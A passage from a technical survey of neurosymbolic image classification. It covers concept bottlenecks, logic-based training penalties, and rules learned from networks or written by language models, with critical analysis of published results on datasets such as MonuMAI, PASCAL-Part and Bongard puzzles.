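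In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to make the unnamed part respond to corrections as well. Their model learns which of its unnamed variables tend to vary with which concepts, so correcting a concept also shifts the related variables. They tested it on pictures of birds and other animals after cutting the number of concepts from 112 to 22 for the birds and from 85 to 9 for the animals. It was more accurate than competing concept-based designs, and corrections still improved its answers. Because the variables still have no names, the method improves control over the model more than it helps explain the model's answers.

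### Declining to answer

A program can also treat disagreement as a reason to give no answer. Machine learning researchers call this selective classification, and *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the usual motive, which is to improve the remaining answers and pass ambiguous cases to human experts. Some evidence suggests that disagreement is a useful signal for when to abstain. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) describes a program that chooses which laboratory experiments to run in a search for enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. When the program skipped the 20% of experiments on which models disagreed most, the success rate was 10.7% higher than when it skipped those with the least confident predictions. The study didn't involve images or hand-written rules, so it supports only the general idea.

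Disagreement between the rules and the network is informative only if the rules are nearly as good as the network. If the Semantic Computing Network gave no answer whenever the tree chose another digit, it would withhold at least 35 correct answers in every 100 to catch at most two errors. The bee results from Mirhaji and colleagues show the same problem, even with much better rules. With the ConvNeXt V2-L backbone, withholding the label whenever the selected rule contradicted it would have removed at least 83 correct labels to catch at most two wrong ones.

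A narrower policy looks more promising. The program could decline to classify an image only when the tree prefers another class and the network's scores for the two classes are close. A person would then decide the cases in which a weak tree can now overturn the network. This policy would not catch the network's confident mistakes. Catching those would require a tree accurate enough to justify overruling a confident network.

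## Deciding through named parts, or training against the rules

In fusion, the network's output can override the rules. A bottleneck prevents this by computing the class only from the detected parts. With a training penalty, the rules influence the network during training, and the network classifies new pictures without them.

### Everything through the concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) set out the usual form of a bottleneck. A network *g* turns the picture *x* into a list of concept scores, and a second, usually much smaller model *f* turns the list into the answer:

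$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

For a medical X-ray, *g* might score bone spurs and other visible signs, and *f* would compute the severity of arthritis from those scores. Since *f* never receives the picture, anything that affects the answer has to pass through the scores. A builder can turn almost any network into a bottleneck by giving one of its layers as many neurons as there are concepts and training each neuron to match one concept.

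The two models can learn independently, in sequence or jointly. In independent training, *f* learns from the concepts that people labelled, so it first meets an uncertain score such as 0.6 when the system is already in use. In sequential training, *f* learns from the scores that *g* actually outputs, and it can learn to discount an unreliable detector. Joint training adjusts both models at once to lower a combined loss:

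$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

A small λ gives predicting the right class more weight in training than predicting the right concepts. The concept scores may then carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a fault called leakage. In the 2020 experiments, all three versions made about as many errors as ordinary networks.

### Fourteen elements and four styles

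Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, built a bottleneck called EXPLANet for historic buildings. They trained it on MonuMAI, a set of 1,092 photographs of façades, most taken by members of the public with a smartphone app. Art experts labelled each façade as Renaissance, Baroque, Gothic or Hispanic-Muslim and drew rectangles around 4,583 architectural elements of 14 kinds.

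The experts' graph of expected elements, described earlier, belongs to this dataset. For example, it links pointed, ogee and trefoil arches to Gothic, and broken pediments and twisted "Solomonic" columns to Baroque. Rounded arches, portholes and lintelled doorways are typical of both Renaissance and Baroque, and together make up 43% of all the marked elements.

EXPLANet first runs an object detector, which draws rectangles and gives each one a probability for its most likely element. The program then adds up the probabilities for each kind of element, which reduces the façade to 14 numbers. One façade in the paper has 1.35 for "rounded arch", 0.2 for "trefoil arch" and 0 for everything else. The 1.35 could come from two fairly confident detections or from several doubtful ones, and the 14 numbers don't include the elements' positions. A network with 11 neurons in its middle layer then computes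 the style from these numbers.

The graph plays no part in this computation. To test it alone, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues replaced the small network with a simple sum, which scores each style by adding up the elements that the graph lists as typical of it. This classified only 54.8% of the façades correctly. Like the digit templates, the sum never subtracts anything, so a pointed arch doesn't count against Baroque. A façade on which the detector finds only doorways and rounded arches gets the same score for Renaissance as for Baroque. The trained network can give a distinctive element more weight than a common one, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues report that it learned to do so for the broken pediment.

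The table gives their results on MonuMAI and on PASCAL-Part, a set of 1,448 photographs of 20 kinds of object with 44 kinds of part. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet are standard object detectors.

| Classifier | Role of the graph | MonuMAI | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over typical elements | Decides the class | 54.8% | – |
| MonuNet, an earlier network | None | 83.1% | – |
| ResNet-101, whole picture | None | 84.9% | 87.2% |
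| EXPLANet with Faster R-CNN | None | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| EXPLANet with RetinaNet | None | 90.4% | 80.3% |
| EXPLANet with Faster R-CNN and SHAP-Backprop | Training penalty | 86.3–88.6% | 79.7–82.7% |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 3.6% over MonuNet. This matches the difference between 86.8% for the weaker plain version of EXPLANet and 83.1% for MonuNet, so neither the graph nor the training penalty contributed to it. MonuNet is also a compressed network meant for phones, which makes ResNet-101 the fairer comparison. The MonuMAI percentages all fit a test set of 219 photographs, a fifth of the collection. If that was the test set, MonuNet got 182 right, ResNet-101 186, and the two plain versions of EXPLANet 190 and 198. The weaker version's lead of four photographs over ResNet-101, or eight over MonuNet, could easily be luck. The stronger version's lead of 12 over ResNet-101 is more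 encouraging, but EXPLANet was also trained on the experts' rectangles, which ResNet-101 never received.

On PASCAL-Part the bottleneck lost 5 to 7 points, much of it because of the part vocabulary. The dataset uses the same label, "leg", for people and sheep. Cars and buses have the same seven parts, including licence plates and mirrors, and cows and sheep have the same nine. Once the program has reduced a picture to a list of parts, it can separate a cow from a sheep only by the number of each part and the detector's confidence. ResNet-101 takes the whole picture as input, so it can also use details such as wool. Architectural elements suit a bottleneck much better because art historians use them to tell styles apart.

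### Penalising contributions the graph doesn't allow

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues bring the graph into training with a method called SHAP-Backprop. It first uses Shapley values, from game theory, to measure how much each element contributed to each style's probability. Suppose a classifier gives "Baroque" a probability of 0.3 with neither of two elements, 0.8 with only a broken pediment, 0.7 with only a Solomonic column and 0.9 with both. The pediment adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The column's is 0.25, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.3 to 0.9. With 14 elements there are too many orders to try, so the program estimates the values from a sample.

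For the façade with the rounded arch, the values add 0.38 in total to the probability of Renaissance. Surprisingly, none of this comes from the rounded arch, the only element that the detector found with any confidence. Missing elements contribute 0.34, mainly the absence of a broken pediment (0.14), a horseshoe arch (0.08) and a pointed arch (0.07). The remaining 0.04 comes from the faint trefoil arch, which the graph lists as typical of Gothic only.

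The next step compares each contribution *S* to the façade's true style with the graph's entry *G*, which is 1 if the element is typical of that style and −1 if it isn't:

$$\beta = \max(0,\ -G \cdot S)$$

If the signs agree, β is 0. If the façade is in fact Renaissance, the trefoil arch has *G* = −1 and *S* = 0.04, so β is 0.04. Missing elements get no penalty, even though they dominated this decision.

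Finally, the program multiplies the detector's loss for that rectangle by 1 + β or, in another version, by *e*^β. In two further versions, it applies the largest multiplier in a photograph to all the photograph's rectangles. The program repeats the whole procedure after every pass through the training pictures, each time training a classifier on the detector's current output.

The penalty therefore changes the detector's training, although it was the classifier that used the element wrongly. If the trefoil arch is a false detection, a larger loss should help remove it. If the arch is really there, the detector only learns to find it more reliably, and nothing directly corrects the classifier for counting it towards Renaissance. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention penalising the classifier but didn't try it.

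The multipliers also increase the loss only slightly, by 4% for the trefoil arch, so it is unsurprising that the four versions classified between one fewer and four more MonuMAI photographs correctly than EXPLANet without the penalty. On PASCAL-Part, accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +0.3 points, and the detector's average precision fell from 36.5% to between 32% and 34%. On MonuMAI, agreement with the graph, measured by the paper's own SHAP GED, improved with both versions that use 1 + β and worsened with both that use *e*^β. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause than the formula, because for a β of 0.16, as large as any contribution in the example, the two multipliers are 1.16 and 1.17.

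### The semantic loss

A penalty can also apply directly to the network's outputs, whatever produced them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, take the probability that the outputs satisfy a rule and use its negative logarithm as the penalty:

$$L_s(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{c\, \models\, \alpha}\ \prod_{i:\, c_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, c_i = 0} (1-p_i)$$

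Here α is the rule and *p*_i is the network's probability for output *i*. The sum over combinations *c* scores the rule under the independence assumption. The program multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

Suppose the rule is "exactly one of two shapes is present", and the network gives a circle probability *p* and a triangle probability *q*. Two combinations satisfy the rule, circle without triangle and triangle without circle, so

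$$L_s = -\ln\big(p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big)$$

| Circle | Triangle | Probability of exactly one | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is the same whether the network gives the circle or the triangle the higher probability, so only labels can settle which shape it is. Training with the penalty turns a small difference between the two probabilities into a large one. If the circle's probability is 0.6 and the triangle's is 0.4, the derivatives push the circle's up and the triangle's down. At 0.9 and 0.9 they push both down, and at exactly 0.5 and 0.5 they are zero. This effect can produce the false certainty that van Krieken and colleagues found in networks that assume independence.

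A penalty of this kind needs no labels, so the network can also learn from unlabelled pictures. Xu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using the rule that each image shows exactly one of the ten digits. When only 100 images had labels, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image was labelled, it made practically no difference (99.34% and 99.36%), because the network's outputs already satisfied the rule. Another penalty, which rewards confident outputs without using any logic, reached 96.3% with 100 labels, so most of the gain came from making the outputs more confident.

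Logic matters more when the outputs have to fit together in a complicated way. In another experiment, a network had to mark the shortest path through a small grid, given a list of the missing connections rather than a picture. On new grids, the penalty raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. Even with the penalty, about 30% of the outputs did not form a valid path.

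### Rules about every picture

Experts often want to write rules such as "every façade with a pointed arch is Gothic". Logic Tensor Networks, which Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, present as a general framework, turn such statements into training penalties. A neural network computes the degree to which "is Gothic" is true of a picture, fuzzy formulas combine such degrees, and a kind of average over the training pictures replaces "every". One common choice is

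$$\text{every} = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-\varphi_k)^m\right)^{1/m}$$

where φ_k is the degree to which the rule holds for picture *k*. If the rule holds fully for nine pictures and not at all for a tenth, the result is 0.9 with *m* = 1 but only 0.37 with *m* = 5. A larger *m* thus makes exceptions count for more. The penalty is 1 minus the degree to which all the rules hold together.

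In *Concept logic trees*, Rodríguez, Cuéllar and Morales (2024) added such penalties to a bottleneck and tested it on MonuMAI and PASCAL-Part. One network scores the concepts, and a soft decision tree uses the scores to compute the class. At each branching point, the tree converts a weighted sum of the concept scores into a probability of going right. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end, where the tree stores a probability for each class. The answer comes from the most probable end point. An ordinary decision tree goes entirely left or right at each branching point, which gives a training algorithm no small changes to work with.

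Experts can write rules about the tree's routes as well as about classes. For PASCAL-Part, Rodríguez and colleagues required animals to go left at the first branching point and vehicles and indoor objects to go right, so that the tree separates broad groups before assigning a class. They report that such rules reduce accuracy only slightly, and on MonuMAI the tree with routing rules was more accurate than the one without them. A penalty on class labels alone doesn't give experts this control. The branching points are still hard to interpret, though, because each may depend on all the concepts at once.

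The rules also don't bind the trained tree. In one model for PASCAL-Part, the 17 rules about parts and classes held to an average degree of about 90%, with the best at 99.6% and the worst at 77.0%. The training labels satisfied the worst rule to 99.99%, so the fault lay with the model and not with the rule. (These are fuzzy degrees, so 77% doesn't mean that 23% of the pictures broke the rule.)

Rodríguez and colleagues also tried replacing the ordinary classification loss with rules such as "every picture labelled Gothic is Gothic". One version needed many more passes through the data and was still much less accurate, so they kept the ordinary loss and used the rules alongside it.

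### Beds are furniture

Many published penalties concern the names of classes rather than shapes. *LOGICSEG* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2023) labels every pixel of a picture at several levels, such as "object", "furniture" and "bed". It uses three kinds of rule: a bed is furniture, furniture must be one of the listed kinds, and a bed is not a chair. If a pixel scores 0.8 for "bed" and 0.5 for "furniture", it breaks the first rule to degree 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Training lowers an average of such values over many pixels.

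Li and colleagues point out that training with the rules doesn't ensure the network's labels will fit the hierarchy on new pictures, so they apply the rules again when the system is in use. For each class, the program raises or lowers the scores of its parent, children and siblings according to the rules, then repeats this once. It then adds up the scores along each complete path from the broadest class to the narrowest and chooses the path with the highest total. Because the program considers only valid paths, it can never label a pixel as both furniture and a pot.

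On street scenes with 124 narrow classes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 37.4% to 40.7%. The training penalties accounted for 2.8 points of this gain and two rounds of reasoning for the other 0.5. With four rounds instead of two, the average fell to 40.0%, slightly below the 40.2% with none. Across four datasets and two kinds of network, the gains for the narrowest classes ranged from 1.1 to 3.3 points.

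Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2026) apply the idea to whole pictures in *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification*. Their network predicts a narrow label such as "rose" and a broad one such as "flower" separately, so the two can conflict. It can also assign support to a set, such as "rose or tulip", when it can't tell which is right. During training, a fuzzy penalty raises the loss when the support for narrow and broad classes doesn't match. After training, another rule replaces the broad label if the network is confident of the narrow one but gives a low probability to the broad class that contains it.

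The table compares an ordinary network with the versions of this system whose results the paper highlights. CIFAR-100 contains small pictures of everyday things, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals.

| | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, with rules | iNaturalist, ordinary | iNaturalist, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow label correct | 85.7% | 85.8–86.0% | 79.0% | 82.0–85.1% |
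| Broad label correct | 92.0% | 92.5–92.9% | 96.1% | 98.2–98.6% |
| Labels consistent | 96.2% | 97.3–97.9% | 98.0% | 99.1–99.4% |

Some of the consistency comes from the final correction rather than training. Lowering the correction's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raised one network's consistency on CIFAR-100 from 97.3% to 97.9%. Looking up the broad class of the narrow label would give perfect consistency, but a rose mistaken for an animal would then also get the wrong broad label. The gain of up to 6 points in narrow labels on iNaturalist is more interesting. Predicting sets without the consistency penalty gave only half a point, so the penalty probably helped, though the comparison doesn't completely isolate its effect.

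The results table in Kilicdere and colleagues' paper shows that the network's confidence in narrow labels became less reliable on iNaturalist, with the calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) rising to between 0.067 and 0.092. They write that this error fell from 0.034 to about 0.009, but the values near 0.009 in the table belong to the broad labels.

### What a person can read when the program decides

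With a bottleneck, a person can read the part scores for a given picture and, in principle, trace how those scores determine the class. If EXPLANet classifies a façade as Gothic because its detector labeled a horseshoe arch as pointed, the person can see the error in the part scores.

The readability of the second step depends on the model that performs it. A single weighted sum is easy to read because each concept contributes its score times its weight. EXPLANet's small network has about 210 weights and a nonlinear layer, and Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues use Shapley values to find out what it does with the elements. So even in this bottleneck, part of the explanation is post hoc. A person could follow the researchers' sum over the graph by hand, but it was far less accurate.

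*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) makes a similar criticism of bottlenecks in general and proposes an alternative called CMR. CMR learns a set of logical rules, uses a network to select one for each picture, then evaluates that rule on the concepts with ordinary logic. Experts can inspect all the rules in advance and prove that certain errors can't happen, but they can't see why the network selects one rule over another.

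When rules serve only as a penalty during training, there may be no readable explanation of the network's decisions. A network trained with the rule "exactly one shape" outputs probabilities like any other network, and a person can check whether they obey the rule but not what led to them. LOGICSEG usefully guarantees that its labels fit together, but "object, furniture, bed" gives no reason to think the thing is a bed. Printing the training rules beside a new decision as its explanation would be wrong, because the network may have broken them or reached the same answer in another way. The soft decision tree is more readable only because it is also a bottleneck.

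### The price in accuracy and labels

Researchers disagree about how much a bottleneck reduces accuracy. The 2020 work found no real loss, but *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that the restriction often makes a classifier less accurate. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) says the same of bottlenecks made from already trained networks. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), results on the standard set of 200 bird species vary widely depending on how the classifier gets from concepts to a class.

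| Model | How it computes the class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Directly from the picture | 81.7% |
| CEM | From a list of numbers for each concept | 81.8% |
| LICEM | By a weighted sum, with new weights for each picture | 70.4% |
| DCR | By a fuzzy rule that a network builds for each picture | 19.8% |
| CMR | By a rule selected from a learned collection | 0.5% |

CMR's 0.5% accuracy is no better than guessing among 200 species. Its training probably failed here, so the result is little evidence of how well good rules could separate the birds. But difficulty in training is itself a drawback of strict logic. CEM avoids the loss of accuracy by relaxing the bottleneck, since its lists can contain information about the picture that isn't covered by any named concept.

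Such extra information doesn't reliably make up for a concept that the vocabulary lacks. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this with computer-drawn robots whose class depended partly on the shape of their feet, which was missing from the list of concepts. Three models that pass on extra information, including CEM, did no better than an ordinary network, even after perfect corrections to the concepts they did have. CEM's numbers did contain the foot shape, since a small predictor trained on robots with new types of foot could read it off 99% of the time. But a predictor trained on the familiar types was right on only 30% to 90% of the new ones, so the model had encoded the shape differently for the new feet.

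Other remedies leave the bottleneck intact. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* trains the step from concepts to class with an ordinary network as the teacher, and adds no unnamed neurons. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual weighted sum with a propositional logic module, because a sum can't express some combinations of concepts.

An unrestricted network's accuracy can no longer safely be treated as the upper limit for a bottleneck, although *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats it that way. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) reports a bottleneck that equalled its teacher on most of six datasets, came within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions, and beat it on flowers, while using far fewer concepts than comparable methods. The loss of accuracy is therefore now small on several ordinary benchmarks, at least for bottlenecks that select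 their own concepts. Accuracy can still suffer when people fix the vocabulary in advance and choose it badly, as with PASCAL-Part.

AnyBottle also needs no concept labels from people, whereas labelling is a large part of the work for EXPLANet. The experts drew about four rectangles per façade in MonuMAI, and adding a new architectural element would require going back through the photographs. Rodríguez and colleagues reduce this work by recording only whether an element is present, which is enough for their tree but loses the element's location. Penalties on class names take even less work. LOGICSEG needs a hierarchy that someone writes once, and the semantic loss can use unlabelled pictures.

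## Rules learned from data or written by language models

A program can learn the rules from labelled pictures, or a language model can write them. These rules often look like hand-written ones, but no person had a reason for including each condition, and in some designs no person chose the terms the rules use.

### Turning a network's filters into facts

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, learn rules from an ordinary convolutional network after its training. The last convolutional layer contains 512 filters, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it appears in the picture. For every picture, the program condenses each filter's responses into one number for their overall strength. The filter counts as "on" if this number exceeds a threshold,

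$$\theta = 0.6\,m + 0.7\,s$$

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's strength over the training pictures. Each picture thus becomes a list of 512 ones and zeros.

A rule-learning program, FOLD-SE-M, then searches these lists for conditions that identify a class and for exceptions to those conditions. A typical rule classifies a picture as class 2 if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off, unless an exception applies. The rules replace all the layers after the filters, so the finished classifier is a bottleneck model whose rules still refer to filters by number.

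Last, the program names each filter that appears in the rules. It takes the ten pictures with the strongest response and compares the area where the filter responded with hand-drawn outlines of objects. If the area is mostly bathtub, the filter's label changes from "54" to "bathtub". If two objects score about equally, the filter gets both names, as in "cabinets1 door1".

In the table, agreement is the share of test pictures on which the rules and the network give the same label. The last column is the total number of conditions in all the rules.

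| Task | Network correct | Rules correct | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 86% | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 44% | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 85% | 99 |

The average over all seven tasks, including two sets of outdoor scenes, was 78%. These results come from networks with extra training that concentrates each class on a few filters. Without that training, the rules for the signs had 418 conditions and got 75% right. Even with it, the result for the signs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 points over five runs.

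Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the rounding. As the number of classes grows, more filters are needed to represent them, and reducing each filter to on or off loses more information. With ten kinds of room, the rules and the network disagree on about half of the pictures, so the rules would poorly explain the network's decisions, though they still describe exactly how the rule-based classifier gets from filters to a label.

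### Almost one neuron per class

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, adapted the method to vision transformers, a newer kind of network. These cut the picture into patches and mix information among all of them, so they have no filters tied to local patterns. Padalkar and Gupta replaced the final layer with 128 new neurons and trained the network with three loss terms. The first makes pictures of the same class switch on similar neurons. The second pushes every output towards 0 or 1, so that rounding the outputs loses very little, and the third keeps most neurons off.

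On the same seven tasks, the rules averaged 98% accuracy, compared with 92.86% for an ordinary vision transformer. They had 12 conditions on average instead of 36. With ten kinds of room, the rules scored 94% and the ordinary transformer 76%. Padalkar and Gupta contrast this gain with an average loss of 10.14 points for NeSyFOLD, but that figure matches the network's accuracy minus the agreement scores. Subtracting the accuracy of NeSyFOLD's rules instead gives a loss of about 12 points.

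The gain probably comes from the new loss, since the rules receive only a rounded version of the network's output. Training an ordinary transformer with the same grouping term would have tested this.

The short rule sets are also less impressive than they seem. The 43 traffic signs took 43 rules with 51 conditions in total, or about 1.2 per rule. Because the loss rewards similar outputs within a class, a neuron can become a detector for a whole class, and a rule may amount to "it is a stop sign if the stop-sign neuron is on". In that case, the network does nearly all the classifying, and the rule has none of the internal structure of the speed-limit tree.

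The rules also have to be read in order, because the first one that holds decides the class. In one list for three kinds of road, the first rule outputs "highway" if there are no buildings, and the fourth outputs "highway" if there are buildings. Both may work in their positions, but neither makes sense on its own, whereas each of the expert-written bee rules does.

### Names before training or after

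EXPLANet uses architectural elements that people named before training, and the training required thousands of labelled rectangles. Because these elements have names, an art historian can dispute a rule about pointed arches without knowing anything about the network.

Naming the symbols after training lets the network learn whichever features separate the classes. This approach also needs far fewer labels, although NeSyFOLD still uses images in which people have outlined the objects. However, a useful feature may not match any ordinary word, and Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some of their symbol names are misleading.

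*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns rules before the relations in them have names. The program groups similar objects and learns rules with placeholders, such as "an unnamed relation holds between an object from group 1 and an object from group 2". A language model that accepts pictures then puts each placeholder into words, based on the objects it covers. Unlike NeSyFOLD's rules, these have variables for individual objects, so they can relate one part of a picture to another.

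Once the filters have names, a person could also write new rules with them. Padalkar and colleagues suggest classifying a picture as a beach if the filters for sand and water are on, without retraining the network. They didn't test this, but it would make adding a class easier, which is an advantage of hand-built trees.

### A few labelled pictures and an expert's corrections

*Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes RAPID, a system for experts who can label only a few dozen pictures. People decide beforehand which facts the rules can use: which objects are present, their colour, number and area, and whether they overlap. Pretrained models extract these facts from each picture, and a program learns the rules.

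The program builds a rule as a list of alternatives. To each alternative, it keeps adding the condition that best separates the class from the others until no labelled picture of another class fits. It then sets aside the pictures that this alternative covers and starts another for the rest. RAPID begins with three labelled pictures. In each round it selects three more for the expert to check, preferring pictures on which the rules for different classes conflict.

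RAPID reached its best accuracy after 12 to 39 labelled pictures, while the networks it was compared with used 60 or 90. The expert can also edit the rules directly, and the middle column shows the results without those edits.

| Task | Best fine-tuned network | RAPID, no rule edits | RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma or healthy eye | 73.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 3 bird species | 74.1% | 66.7% | 86.1% |
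| 3 occupations | 97.8% | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| 3 kinds of road | 92.9% | 73.8% | 83.3% |

A script took the place of an expert in the experiment. It corrected the labels and, in each round, replaced one faulty alternative with one from a set of rules that Wang and colleagues had written. With the rule replacements alone, RAPID reached the same final accuracy on all four tasks. The hand-written rules therefore added 7 to 19 points on every task except glaucoma. Without them, the learned rules were less accurate than the best network on those three tasks. The small number of labels is also somewhat misleading for the birds, because RAPID used attribute detectors already trained on a large labelled collection.

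The best glaucoma rule classifies an eye as diseased if the cup-to-disc ratio, which compares the hollow in the head of the optic nerve with the whole head, is above 0.31. A doctor could check that at a glance. The best rule for the Orange-crowned Warbler has 15 alternatives, one of which requires only that the bird's eye is not black, and another only a red breast. This rule may separate three species in one set of photographs, but a birdwatcher would not accept it as a description of the warbler.

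Each rule must fit every labelled example perfectly, so a single wrong label can produce a rule that makes no sense, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Asking a language model for the symbols

A language model can write rules without labelled pictures, but the rules may use properties that pictures can't show. An earlier system, Symbol-LLM, gives the model only the name of the class. For the basophil, a type of white blood cell, the model produced the condition "presence of an allergic stimulus". Basophils take part in allergic reactions, but a picture of a cell can't show the stimulus. For satellite pictures of dense housing, the model produced "high demand for housing".

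In *Concept-RuleNet* (AAAI 2026), Sinha, Xiong and colleagues try to prevent this by starting from the training pictures. A vision-language model first lists what is visible in a sample from each class. The language model GPT-4o-mini then uses these lists to propose symbols and combine up to three of them into a rule, such as "dark-stained basophilic nuclei and presence of basophilic granules". GPT-4o-mini also rates each rule's plausibility, and the system discards rules rated 0.7 or lower.

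To classify a new picture, a vision-language model gives each symbol a probability of being present. A rule's score is its lowest symbol probability, and a class's score is that of its best rule. The system then combines this with the vision-language model's direct prediction:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{direct} + \lambda\,\text{rules}$$

This method also uses fusion, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. In one example, the direct prediction was 0.48 for "basophil" and 0.52 for "eosinophil", another white blood cell. The basophil rules scored 0.95, which raises the combined score for "basophil" to about 0.72 if the two parts are weighted equally.

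Concept-RuleNet beat Symbol-LLM by about 5 percentage points on average over five datasets. On satellite pictures with one of the models, direct prediction was 41.3% accurate, Symbol-LLM 48.0% and Concept-RuleNet 57.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 75 pictures, in which case Concept-RuleNet would have classified seven more pictures correctly than Symbol-LLM. When Sinha and colleagues raised λ to 0.9, which left the decision almost entirely to the rules, accuracy fell to 48.0%.

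The medical results are too poor for the rules to be useful explanations. On eight types of blood cell, where random guessing would get 12.5% accuracy, the best version got 19.4%. The best result on skin lesions was 66.3%, but about two thirds of those images show ordinary moles, so always answering "mole" would do about as well. Adding conditions that must be absent, taken from other classes' rules, helped a little, raising one blood-cell result from 18.1% to 21.4%.

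Sinha and colleagues report up to 50% fewer hallucinated symbols (those that don't appear in the pictures), based on a vision-language model's estimates of how likely each symbol was to be present. Judging by the examples, the training pictures very probably made the symbols more visual, but the 50% figure depends on a model whose direct predictions for blood cells were no better than guessing.

### Searching for a program

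*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer et al., CVPR 2026) uses a vision-language model only to describe pictures and finds the rules by search. The system receives a few pictures that fit an unknown rule and a few that don't. The model proposes a vocabulary of objects, properties and actions, then describes every picture in those terms. The search combines these symbols with fixed functions, such as "exists", "count", "and" and "not", and selects the program that classifies the most examples correctly. In one task, the program requires both a birthday cake and candles. When prompted for a rule directly, the model produced "contains a candle or candles", which was also true of a picture that didn't fit.

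There are far too many possible programs to try them all in the ten seconds allowed, so the search begins with promising symbols. Each symbol gets the weight

$$w = \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{N_{\text{pos}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{n_{\text{pos}}+n_{\text{neg}}}$$

where *n*_pos and *n*_neg are the numbers of fitting and non-fitting pictures that contain it, and *N*_pos is the number of fitting pictures. A symbol found in all six fitting pictures and one other gets 1 × 6/7, or 0.86.

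Averaged over five datasets, the programs were 5.5 to 13.5 points more accurate than the same models answering directly. The largest gains, 16 to 40 points, were on drawn scenes with complicated logical rules. The method also used less computation. On photographs with such rules, GPT-5 scored 78.5% with long reasoning and 81.8% with a program and no long reasoning, while producing about a seventh as much text. (Each figure comes from one run, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model.)

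Unlike in Concept-RuleNet, the program alone determines the classification in this system, so a person who edits the vocabulary knows that the edit can affect the result. Wüst and colleagues found that some programs for the drawn scenes used "red" and "gold", colours that separated the examples only by coincidence. Deleting the two words improved accuracy by 13.3%. However, the descriptions don't track individual objects, so Wüst and colleagues say the method is of limited use for spatial relations. For example, it could not express that the 5 is to the left of the 0.

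### When the right word is missing

Some rules need a concept that nobody thought to put in the vocabulary. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a set of puzzles of this kind in 1970. Each has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver must find the rule that separates them. In puzzle 19, the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one. A vocabulary of lines, arcs and loops does not include necks, and other puzzles may need other concepts that it lacks.

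Wüst and colleagues' programs scored between 49% and 58% on photographs that represent abstract concepts, where guessing would get 50%. The system can add new words for each task, but its functions for using them stay the same. Those functions check whether something exists and count objects, which is not enough to measure where a shape narrows.

In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) let a model write new measurements for every puzzle. The model proposes 12 rules in English and tries to turn each into short Python programs. It leaves thresholds open, such as how long a shape must be to count as "elongated", and a separate procedure fits them to the drawings. If no program classifies at least 90% of the examples correctly, the model classifies the drawings directly from the English rule.

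With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this system solved 51 of 99 puzzles, compared with 44 for the model alone and 47 for the average person. The best five people averaged about 63. The model dates from early 2025, so current models would probably solve more.

Langenfeld and colleagues also gave the system the correct rule and tested how well it applied that rule to new drawings. Programs did better than rules in words on spatial puzzles (79% against 74%), but worse on puzzles about general concepts (86% against 90%) and numbers (76% against 88%). Even freshly written code fails to capture some rules that are easy to put into words. A program can easily count things once it has identified them, but in these puzzles each drawing may have to be divided into parts in a different way.

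Other failures occurred before any code was written. In puzzle 75, a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. Models could recognise triangles and concave shapes in other puzzles, but the system never proposed a rule that combined them, so it had no correct rule to test.

### Alexplainable

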